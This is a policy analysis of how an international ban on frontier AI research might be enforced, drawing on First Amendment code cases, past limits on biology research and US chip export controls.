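American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and the researcher's own government could supervise them to prevent misconduct. The interviewers would still need to tell who was lying. Scher proposes research into lie detection but notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Even a fairly good test would flag mostly innocent people if few researchers were breaking the ban. If 100 of the 20,000 researchers are breaking it, and the test catches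 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, it will flag 80 offenders and 1,990 innocent people. Inspectors could use the results to decide whom to investigate next, as Scher suggests, but a government that treated them as proof would punish about 25 innocent researchers for every guilty one.

Scher expects whistle-blowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways of finding secret projects. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A share of the fine might tempt an employee of a private company, but an engineer in a secret government laboratory would have no fine to share and might be in physical danger, so the treaty also offers asylum to informants and their families.

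Companies such as OpenAI would have to declare themselves and accept closer supervision. Auditors could work full time in their offices, as federal inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could read a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Outsiders would need some assurance that the company had shown the system everything and that nobody could fool it. Researchers might also have to register controlled projects in advance, which would make it harder for someone doing forbidden work to call it an accident.

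Imperfect checks might still deter most people, because few researchers want to risk prison and few investors want to fund a crime. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, the threefold gain that now takes a year would take ten years at 10% and a century at 1%. Scher calls the estimate speculative, and it may matter less as AI systems take over more of the work.

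### When AI does the research

A secret project now needs both experts and chips, but Scher writes that it will need only chips once AI systems are good enough at research. Fewer people would then be involved, so interviews would reveal less and there would be fewer potential whistle-blowers. METR's November estimate that AI already accounts for most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's models suggests that this change has begun.

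To check how people use finished models, inspectors could use software to scan users' requests and the models' answers for signs of AI research, much as companies already scan for attempts to make biological weapons. Regulators could also allow chips to run only approved models. They might try to keep new models from becoming good at AI research. Scher suggests, for example, limiting code to 5% of a model's training data, though this would probably make models worse at ordinary programming too. All of these checks depend on finding the chips, since they cannot stop someone from running an existing model on an unmonitored machine.

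Scher argues that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensive monitoring of people. This is true of agents working inside a laboratory, but scanning every request to a chatbot also means reading what its users write. Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse some of these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

### Computer code as speech

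In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of free speech is a serious obstacle to Article VIII. Ratifying the treaty would not remove this obstacle, because a treaty cannot override the Constitution. The protection is strongest against prior restraints, government orders that forbid publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that enforcing a classification scheme for AI research could amount to a prior restraint. The government would then have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

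The closest precedents on computer science are about encryption. As a doctoral student, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him it was a munition and that he needed a licence to publish it abroad or post it on the internet. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three judges held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. They struck down the licensing rules because officials had unlimited discretion, could delay a decision indefinitely by referring it to the president, and did not have to defend a refusal in court. The third judge thought that encryption code was mainly a tool, and that most people who obtained it wanted to use it rather than read it.

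In *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit majority stressed that its ruling was narrow and that much software is not expressive. The opinion isn't binding precedent, because the court withdrew it that September so a larger panel could rehear the case.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on a website to show students how computers work. The government let him export a printed book chapter that contained such code but required a licence for an electronic copy. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that courts should consider what the code does when they decide whether the government may regulate it. The court wrote that national security can outweigh free speech if the government shows that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it. It sent the case back to the lower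 court without deciding whether the encryption rules passed that test.

In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, so protection for code does not guarantee a right to publish it.

Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect the algorithms used to train AI, because engineers write them, read them and discuss them. Model weights are less likely to be protected, because they are numbers that instruct a machine and that nobody can read as an argument. A government could therefore restrict the release of a dangerous model more easily than a paper explaining how to make one, but Article VIII needs to stop such papers.

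### The hydrogen bomb article

American law already treats discoveries in one area of science as secret from the moment they are made. The Atomic Energy Act defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material, or the use of that material to generate energy, except what the government has declassified. The definition covers even what a private citizen works out without access to government documents. Scher and colleagues cite the Act as a precedent for their research controls.

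The government tested this power in 1979, when *The Progressive* magazine planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine said the article came from public sources. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (W.D. Wis. 1979), Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication. He did not think that anyone could build a bomb from the article, but he found that it might help a medium-sized country build one faster. He ruled for the government because of what he called a "disparity of risk". A mistaken ruling against the government could lead to nuclear war, while a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously damage its rights but could be corrected by a later court.

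The injunction did not keep the information secret for long. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator and identified public sources for it. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. The government also reclassified reports that a researcher had found in a public library at Los Alamos. The judge's later opinion on whether to lift the injunction was secret, so the defendants could not read it. The government abandoned the case after other publications revealed the information, and the magazine published the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No higher court decided whether Warren's ruling was correct.

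Warren's reasoning fits the case for restricting AI research well. If superintelligence could kill everyone, a court could never undo the mistake of allowing a crucial paper, but it could later release a paper it had wrongly blocked. Warren also relied on a specific law against disclosing the information, and Congress could pass a similar law for AI. The Supreme Court has accepted some restrictions on speech without proof of imminent harm. In 2010 it upheld a ban on training terrorist groups even in peaceful skills such as resolving conflicts, because any help might free up resources for violence.

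But the hydrogen bomb was a known danger in 1979, and no AI system has caused destruction on a comparable scale. An AI paper would also lead to catastrophe much less directly. A method that makes training 10% cheaper would contribute to disaster only after many other discoveries and a decision to build something dangerous, so it is hard to call the damage immediate. The same method might help to design medicines, whereas Warren saw no reason why the public needed the technical details of a bomb. If the disparity of risk were enough by itself, a government could suppress almost any research by describing a terrible enough outcome, however unlikely.

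A ban on publishing ordinary AI research would probably fail in an American court unless the evidence of danger became much stronger. A ban on certain experiments has better prospects, because it restricts what researchers do while leaving them free to discuss the experiments. Requiring a licence to publish falls in between. To survive, a licensing scheme would need clear criteria and a short deadline for decisions, and officials would have to justify any refusal promptly before a judge.

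Clear criteria might be out of date by the time they took effect. Mark and Scher describe the usual steps for a major federal rule: up to 90 days of White House review, a public comment period of 30 to 180 days, and up to 90 more days of review. Together these can take 360 days, not counting drafting, and training methods might become almost three times as efficient in that time. Congress could exempt the agency from most of these steps, but then researchers would have less chance to point out that a definition covered harmless work.

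British law would be less of an obstacle to a bill like Sobel's. The European Convention on Human Rights, which British courts apply, protects free expression but allows restrictions that are necessary for national security. British courts also cannot strike down an Act of Parliament.

The EU's AI Act avoids most of the conflict by exempting models that developers build and use solely for scientific research and development. It also generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A university could therefore train an enormous model for purely scientific purposes without a company's duties, whereas MIRI's treaty would forbid the training run no matter who did it. The exemption protects academic freedom, but the danger that worries MIRI can arise in a laboratory before anyone has a product to sell.

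### What researchers would do instead

Researchers may stop publishing long before anyone prosecutes them. The Ninth Circuit found ample evidence that some cryptographers were already censoring themselves for fear that their statements might affect later licence applications. Bernstein exchanged many letters with the government without finding out how the rules applied to Snuffle, which filled fewer than four printed pages. Most researchers would not go to that much trouble for one paper.

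Secrecy can slow a rival, as it did in the Second World War. From 1940, physicists around Leo Szilard withheld papers that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb, including a measurement indicating that graphite would work well in a reactor. According to a history that Mark and Scher quote, German scientists got similar measurements wrong and chose heavy water, which they never had enough of. The German mistake lasted partly because nobody had published the correct result. Safety researchers who could not publish would also find it harder to catch each other's mistakes, possibly including ones about whether a model is safe.

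Other researchers would change fields. In 1945 the physicist Samuel Allison warned that if wartime controls continued, nuclear scientists might turn to studying the colour of butterfly wings. Such departures would serve the purpose of Article VIII. But the most law-abiding researchers would probably leave first, so those still doing forbidden work would tend to be the people who cared least about the rules, and perhaps about the risks.

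Governments could pay AI experts to do other work. In 1994 the United States and other countries set up a centre to employ former Soviet weapons scientists on peaceful projects, and Scher and colleagues suggest using similar incentives. Paying each of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies $500,000 a year would cost $2.5 billion, a small sum compared with the more than $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2024. However, some of these people could earn much more from a secret project.

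Safety researchers would be in a particularly difficult position because they have to study capable models closely and may discover how to improve them. The draft requires each government to create a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries of restricted methods. A young researcher who used it might lose the right to publish two years of work and attract inspectors' attention. The researcher would be safer studying an old, weak model, or avoiding the parts of a model where a useful discovery seemed likely. The division could reduce this problem by ruling quickly, protecting people who report accidental discoveries in good faith, and letting cleared colleagues read and credit work that it keeps secret.

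## What earlier limits on research did

Biologists have worked under limits on their research since the 1970s, so there is some evidence about whether scientists stop, move the work or find another way to do it. Most of the American limits only stopped the government from paying for certain experiments, and anyone with other funding could still do them legally. Bans on the research itself are rarer, and the clearest example is the ban on making genetically edited babies.

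### A limit on federal money for stem cells

In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any kind of cell in the body. Scientists hoped to use them to repair damaged organs, but obtaining them meant destroying embryos. A stem cell line is a population of these cells that keeps renewing itself in the laboratory. In August 2001 President George W. Bush decided that federal grants could pay for research on existing lines, but not for creating or studying new ones.

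The rule was easy to apply because it depended only on when somebody had created the line. Federal agencies enforced it through their grants, and a laboratory that also worked on newer lines had to keep that work physically separate. The commercial rewards were promising, and Geron, a biotechnology company, had paid for Thomson's original work, but treatments were many years away.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated how much research the United States lost because of the policy. It took 16 papers that had founded the field and counted how many later papers cited them each year, as a measure of follow-up research. It compared these counts with those for 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had also pioneered that field in 1998, but the policy did not affect it.

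The comparison matters because other countries were catching up with the United States in most of biology. Suppose that before the policy American scientists published 100 papers on RNA interference and 100 on stem cells, and so did foreign scientists. Afterwards the Americans publish 150 on RNA interference and 90 on stem cells, while foreign scientists publish 200 on each. Judging by RNA interference, the Americans should have published 150 papers on stem cells, so 90 is a shortfall of 40%, even though their output fell by only 10%.

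| Years | Estimated shortfall in American stem cell papers |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% |
| 2002–2003 | 59% |
| 2004–2007 | 29% |

By 2007 the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. The large shortfall in 2001 is surprising, because Bush announced the policy in August and a project usually takes at least six months to produce a paper. Furman and colleagues think uncertainty after the 2000 election may explain it. The new administration had frozen grant applications that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had already invited. Scientists may have been avoiding the field before they knew what the rule would be.

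The recovery came mostly from researchers who could find other money or partners. The average shortfall was about 33% at the top 25 American universities and 46% elsewhere, and the top universities recovered almost completely after 2003. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 that had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of American papers with foreign co-authors fell in 2001, but there was no apparent effect after that.

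These estimates depend on the comparison field. When Furman and colleagues used research on adult and animal stem cells instead, they found a clear American shortfall only in 2002 and 2003. They consider that comparison unreliable because scientists could switch between the two fields. But switching should have made the shortfall look larger. Either the policy also held back research in the comparison field, or the main estimate is too high.

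*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015), a later study, found no significant overall effect. It counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010. American scientists contributed to 34% of them, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because only 42 of the 1,847 papers appeared in the first five years, so the total mostly reflects the period after American research had begun to recover. By then, state governments were also funding the research, with $250 million in 2007 alone.

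Stricter rules in other countries seem to have had more effect. Vakili and colleagues identified ten countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, that restricted embryonic stem cell research, usually by making some of it illegal. Scientists could not get around such a ban by finding a private donor. From 1999 to 2010 these countries produced 28% of papers on other stem cells but only 11% of those on human embryonic stem cells, a share about 60% smaller. The study compares countries rather than research before and after a law, so it cannot separate the effect of the laws from that of the public hostility behind them.

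### Measuring what moves

Displacement is the movement of restricted work to another place, method or developer that the limit does not cover. For a danger that crosses borders, the useful measure is the extra work done elsewhere divided by the work prevented at home. At 100%, the limit has moved the research without reducing the total amount.

The stem cell studies cannot provide this number, because they measure American research only relative to foreign research. Suppose each side has 100 projects. If 20 American projects move abroad, American output falls to 67% of foreign output (80 projects against 120), but the world has lost no research. If 33 American projects end and none move, the percentage is the same (67 against 100), but the world has lost a sixth of its research.

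Some stem cell work does seem to have moved abroad. According to Vakili and colleagues, American scientists in stem cell research worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other fields. They also cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people in the field described American reluctance as an opportunity for their own countries. But those countries were investing more in science anyway, and nobody knows how much stem cell research they would have done if Bush had not acted.

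### Virus research and the choice of definition

Gain-of-function research alters a virus or another disease-causing agent so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. Supporters want to know which natural mutations to watch for, while critics fear that an infected laboratory worker could start a pandemic. According to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, two groups reported in 2012 that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, and the uproar led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research.

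In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the U.S. government stopped new funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful in mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. Agencies stopped work under federal contracts but asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. The pause did not apply to private research. That gap probably mattered less than it did for stem cells, because making a flu virus more contagious seldom leads to a product anyone can sell.

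The pause stopped 21 projects at first, but officials later exempted 10 of them, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. By the time NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, its director thought the other 11 were "probably obsolete", Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reported. For some of the work, the pause delayed the dangerous step while safer preparation for it continued. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the ferret studies, told CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that his team had been looking for mutations that help bird flu adapt to mammals, without using live virus. Once the pause ended, he planned to propose testing those mutations in viruses.

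The government replaced the pause with case-by-case reviews. One condition was that scientists had no equally effective, less risky way to answer their question. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, pointed out that a scientist could always meet this condition by asking a narrow enough question. For example, only a dangerous experiment can show whether a particular strain could easily evolve to spread between ferrets.

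A short list of viruses also left room for argument about what the pause covered. In 2016 NIH staff asked an internal committee about a project by EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that worked with scientists in Wuhan, to combine parts of different coronaviruses. The committee decided that the pause did not apply, relying largely on EcoHealth's assurances, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know. The decision is not evidence about the origin of covid-19, but it shows why a regulator should not depend on an applicant to interpret the rule.

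President Trump took a broader approach. On 5 May 2025, the day before a Biden-era oversight policy was due to take effect, he ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The White House science office had 120 days to replace the Biden policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The office missed the deadline, as Reason (2025) reported, and the new policy came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. Projects that might fall under the order stayed suspended in the meantime. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill could drag on in the same way.

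NIH suspended more than 40 awards in 2025, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research, according to the Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for such research. Staff at NIH's infectious disease institute had first drawn up a longer list of projects, then removed those they judged safe. NIH's leadership said the staff should not have made that judgment and ordered a pause on the full list, according to a statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. The restored projects included nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers had considered safe, according to Treatment Action Group's *TAG statement on suspension of TB funding over White House gain-of-function fictions*. A wrongly suspended tuberculosis study was much less likely to embarrass NIH's leaders than a dangerous one they had missed.

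The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines the forbidden work by seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment. Federal money may not pay for research that seeks or achieves one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving one, if the result could seriously harm society. Research that only might lead to such an outcome needs an independent review if experts would expect the outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. The American AI bill sets no minimum likelihood for traits that "could lead to" superintelligence.

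Even so, some scientists who support tighter rules fear that the policy is too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the American Society for Microbiology said the policy defines the research too broadly and would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. The 2014 list of viruses was clearer but easier to work around. Choosing between a compute threshold and a capability test for AI involves much the same trade-off.

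Scientists must declare in writing whether their project meets the definition. The review board may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year. If it audits that many at random, someone who makes one false declaration a year has about a 76% chance of being audited within five years. Violators can lose federal research money for up to five years, which would ruin most academic laboratories. The policy also makes compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, a law that lets whistle-blowers sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

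The policy still applies only to institutions that take federal money, and according to its text, stopping all such research in the United States would require a new law. It mostly exempts work done purely on computers, including the design of new biological agents. Between 2000 and mid-2022, American researchers contributed to about half of the world's publications on altering what pathogens can do, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Much of the field is therefore outside the US government's control. There seems to be no study of the 2014 pause like the one by Furman and colleagues, so the pause's effect on research in other countries is unknown.

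### The moratorium that scientists imposed on themselves

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. Some of them worried about what they might create. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, into DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

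Nobody had legal power to enforce the request, but no scientist is known to have defied it. Compliance was easier because few laboratories could do the experiments and the researchers mostly knew each other. The moratorium was also short and narrow. In February 1975, after seven months, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to let most of the work resume under safety rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments would remain off limits.

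NIH turned the Asilomar rules into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines bound institutions only as a condition of NIH funding, and still do (NIH 2026). Congress considered several bills to cover private companies as well but passed none.

Commercial competition soon tested the rules. By 1978 several groups were racing to use bacteria to make human insulin, a product with millions of potential customers. A Harvard team needed a maximum-security laboratory to work with the human gene, so it moved the experiment to Porton Down, a British military site, where contamination ruined it. Scientists working with Genentech, a start-up that did not depend on NIH money, built the gene from chemicals instead. The guidelines barely restricted synthetic DNA, and Genentech won the race. A third team, at the University of California, San Francisco, had broken the guidelines in 1977 by using a DNA carrier before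 NIH certified it. The team said it later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

Asilomar is therefore better evidence that scientists will accept a short delay than that they will give up research permanently. Berg's colleagues expected to resume their experiments, and they did. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in the late 1970s, as experience suggested that most of the work was safe. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards but requires less paperwork for low-risk research.

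### The ban on genetically edited babies

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that a child can pass the change on to later generations. In a 2020 survey, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions. No country expressly allowed it. Many of the countries that prohibit such pregnancies still allow laboratory research.

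This ban is much easier to define than a ban on superintelligence, because placing an embryo in a womb is a single act and a doctor knows when it happens. Enforcement varies by country. British law provides for up to ten years in prison. Since 2015, the US Congress has used annual spending laws to stop the drug regulator from considering trial applications. China's 2003 guidelines forbade the practice but carried no criminal penalty.

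In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos edited to resist HIV. The announcement came after a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* found the project in a Chinese register of clinical trials. Several American scientists had known about the plan, and at least one had known about the pregnancy, but none made this public. Their silence is discouraging for any AI law that relies on whistle-blowers, although they had no duty to report the experiment and no obvious authority to report it to.

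A third child was born in 2019. That December, a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The court had to use that charge because China had no specific offence for editing babies' genes. The government added one in 2021, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

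No other births from edited embryos are known. The bans are probably part of the reason, but demand has also been weak. Editing can cause unintended changes to DNA, and most couples who carry a genetic disease can avoid passing it on by screening embryos instead. Companies could also make money from editing that patients do not pass on to their children. In 2023 American regulators approved the first such treatment to use CRISPR, the gene-editing tool that He Jiankui used. Its list price was $2.2 million per patient.

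Investors have recently become more interested in embryo editing, despite the ban. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive, an American start-up with $30 million in funding, was working on embryo editing and had considered doing it in the United Arab Emirates. Preventive said it was still studying whether the technique was safe. If such companies move abroad and succeed, the ban will look less effective than it did when almost nobody was trying to get around it.

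### Technologies that nobody pursued

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, collected more examples in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) to answer the claim that somebody will inevitably build any valuable technology. They include human cloning, geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills roughly half a million people a year. Grace also notes that, without a formal agreement, countries have mostly avoided human genetic modification, although it might make them more competitive.

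One objection to a list of technologies that societies held back is that it leaves out the failed attempts. Suppose the list has ten entries. If societies tried to hold back 12 technologies, restraint worked 83% of the time, but if they tried to hold back 100, it worked 10% of the time. A fair count would include the church's 1139 ban on using crossbows against Christians and the 1899 declaration against dropping explosives from balloons, neither of which lasted. The count would also miss some successes, because researchers who abandon an idea early may leave no record of it.

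Grace's main point still holds despite the objection, since one real counterexample is enough to show that technology can sometimes be stopped. But the objection means that nobody can use the list to estimate the chance that a ban on AGI would work.

It is also hard to tell how much people gave up in each case. There may be little demand for human cloning. Nuclear power still supplies about a tenth of the world's electricity, so societies restrained it without abandoning it. The strep A vaccine is a more persuasive example of restraint because the need for it was obvious. American regulators barred such vaccines in the late 1970s after a safety scare and did not lift the rule until the mid-2000s. The case is also a warning, because the rule took more than 25 years to remove and may have led to many deaths.

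### How far the comparison with AGI goes

AGI would be much more profitable than anything in these cases. The federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005, according to Furman and colleagues, and private funding was probably similar. Both sums are tiny compared with private investment in AI. A medical company also needs a drug regulator's approval before it can sell a product, whereas an AI company can often start selling a new model within weeks.

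Furman and colleagues expected scientists to work around a funding limit most when their field is exciting, other money is available and they disagree with the reason for the limit. The first two conditions clearly hold for AI. The third holds only partly, because some researchers at the leading companies have endorsed a ban. Since the AI industry barely depends on government grants, cutting them off would achieve very little, and a limit on AGI research would have to restrict the research itself.

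AI also involves more people, many of them in rival countries. Berg needed to persuade a small community of biologists, while thousands of engineers now work on frontier models. But only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, so a government would have to control fewer organisations than one might expect from the number of researchers.

Copying is a bigger problem. The edited embryos in Shenzhen did not enable anyone else to edit embryos, but a thief who copies the weights of a finished AI model can run it on rented chips. Viruses also copy themselves, which makes gain-of-function research the closest of these cases to AI. But even a virologist needs a suitable laboratory and some skill to work with a stolen sample.

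Supporters of a limit reply that advanced AI needs equipment that is hard to hide. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, whereas He Jiankui's experiment required little more than a laboratory and a fertility clinic. Biology's nearest equivalent to these chips is custom-made DNA, and the 2025 executive order also told officials to revise the rules on where federally funded researchers get it. But a useful amount of DNA fits in an envelope, so it is easier to hide than a data centre.

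This advantage applies mainly to large training runs, because researchers can develop many new methods on a few chips. A limit on AI could still work despite some hidden research if the results were useless without a large cluster, but it would then depend heavily on governments' control of the chips. Governments could not rely on a similar barrier when limiting biological research.

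## Limits on chips and data centres

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. No other law in force limits an input to frontier AI on this scale, so these controls are the best evidence on whether a government can keep chips from developers, and on what those developers do instead.

The American limits on chip sales are weaker evidence about a general limit on AGI research, because the government wanted to slow a rival rather than the technology itself. In January 2025 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said a new version of the rules would ensure that the infrastructure for training frontier AI "happens either in America or in the jurisdictions of our closest allies", according to Hindustan Times' *White House unveils new AI chip sale limits amid industry opposition*. American companies could still buy as many chips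 as they could afford.

### Four years of changing rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes its first rule, which covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking. Companies needed a licence to sell these products to China, and officials would usually refuse one. The rule treated a chip as advanced only if it could both calculate quickly and exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia made a version of the H100 for China with slower connections. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection test. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the H100's speed and was legal to sell there. Nvidia has designed chips to stay under a threshold at least twice, although there is little evidence that AI developers trim their training runs for the same reason.

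The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) tightened the rules again that December and also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. A month later the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped sales of computing power to most countries, but the Trump administration never enforced it.

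President Trump's policy has alternated between tightening and loosening export controls. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for H20 exports, and in July it relented, but China then restricted imports of the chip. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way for exports of a much better chip, the H200. Officials now review applications for chips up to that level case by case. According to the text in the Federal Register, a company's shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half its shipments to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips before they are exported. Chips that enter the United States on their way to a foreign customer face a 25% tariff, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced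 AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The government therefore in effect taxes exports of chips made for Nvidia in Taiwan.

The newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts Chinese-owned firms' access to rented chips. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives these firms access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 has about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000 units, so the limit is about 750 H100s. At half of capacity, 750 H100s could reach MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month but would need more than eight years to reach 10²⁶. The limit therefore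 leaves room for ordinary business and small research projects, though a Chinese company could presumably rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected data centres.

The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with some exceptions. It also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its control on exporting the weights of advanced models (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese customers may need authorisation within 90 days (Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026). That period runs into February 2027, so 2026 comparisons of American and Chinese AI are almost no use for judging the new rule.

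### How far behind China is

China is far behind the United States in AI hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, had about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate was based partly on Horinger's power use, worked out from satellite images of its cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site reached the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips in August 2026. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest data centre was that size about two years earlier, in August 2024.

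The models are much closer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days downloadable models took to match scores that proprietary models had already achieved. On 3 December the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap is wider in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, leading the downloadable ones. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two slightly older Chinese models and, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, reported a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On general tests, Epoch AI found an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, so there is no clear trend.

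It may seem odd that a country so short of chips can be only months behind. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute. A rough calculation shows how much delay to expect. The compute in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, and better methods are worth perhaps another threefold, so the leaders' effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. If a follower uses the same methods and always has the same fraction of the leader's compute, then

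*delay in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(15)*

| Leader's compute compared with follower's | Delay |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months |
| 4 times | 6 months |
| 16 times | 12 months |
| 100 times | 20 months |

Each further cut in a rival's compute delays it by less than the size of the cut suggests. The Institute for Progress estimated from test scores that a 16-fold compute advantage would give a 13-month lead, but it observed a lead of only 6.5 months. It attributes the difference to Chinese companies' distillation of American models. China has rejected American accusations of malicious distillation. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 scored close to the leading models on popular tests but much lower in hacking and mathematics, a pattern that could come from copying.

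A worldwide limit on chips would probably cause more delay than these figures imply. Nobody could copy models more advanced than the limit allowed, and the leaders' compute would stop growing too. A developer with a sixteenth of the compute it needed would have to wait for more efficient methods, which would take about two and a half years if efficiency tripled each year.

Some of the gap may come from China's goals rather than its access to chips. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a tool and are not trying to achieve AGI. A country with that aim has less reason to pay for the largest possible training run.

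### What Chinese companies did about the shortage

Some Chinese companies bought smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations, most of them unproven in court, account for nearly 300,000. The rest of the estimate depends on a guess about how much smuggling escapes notice.

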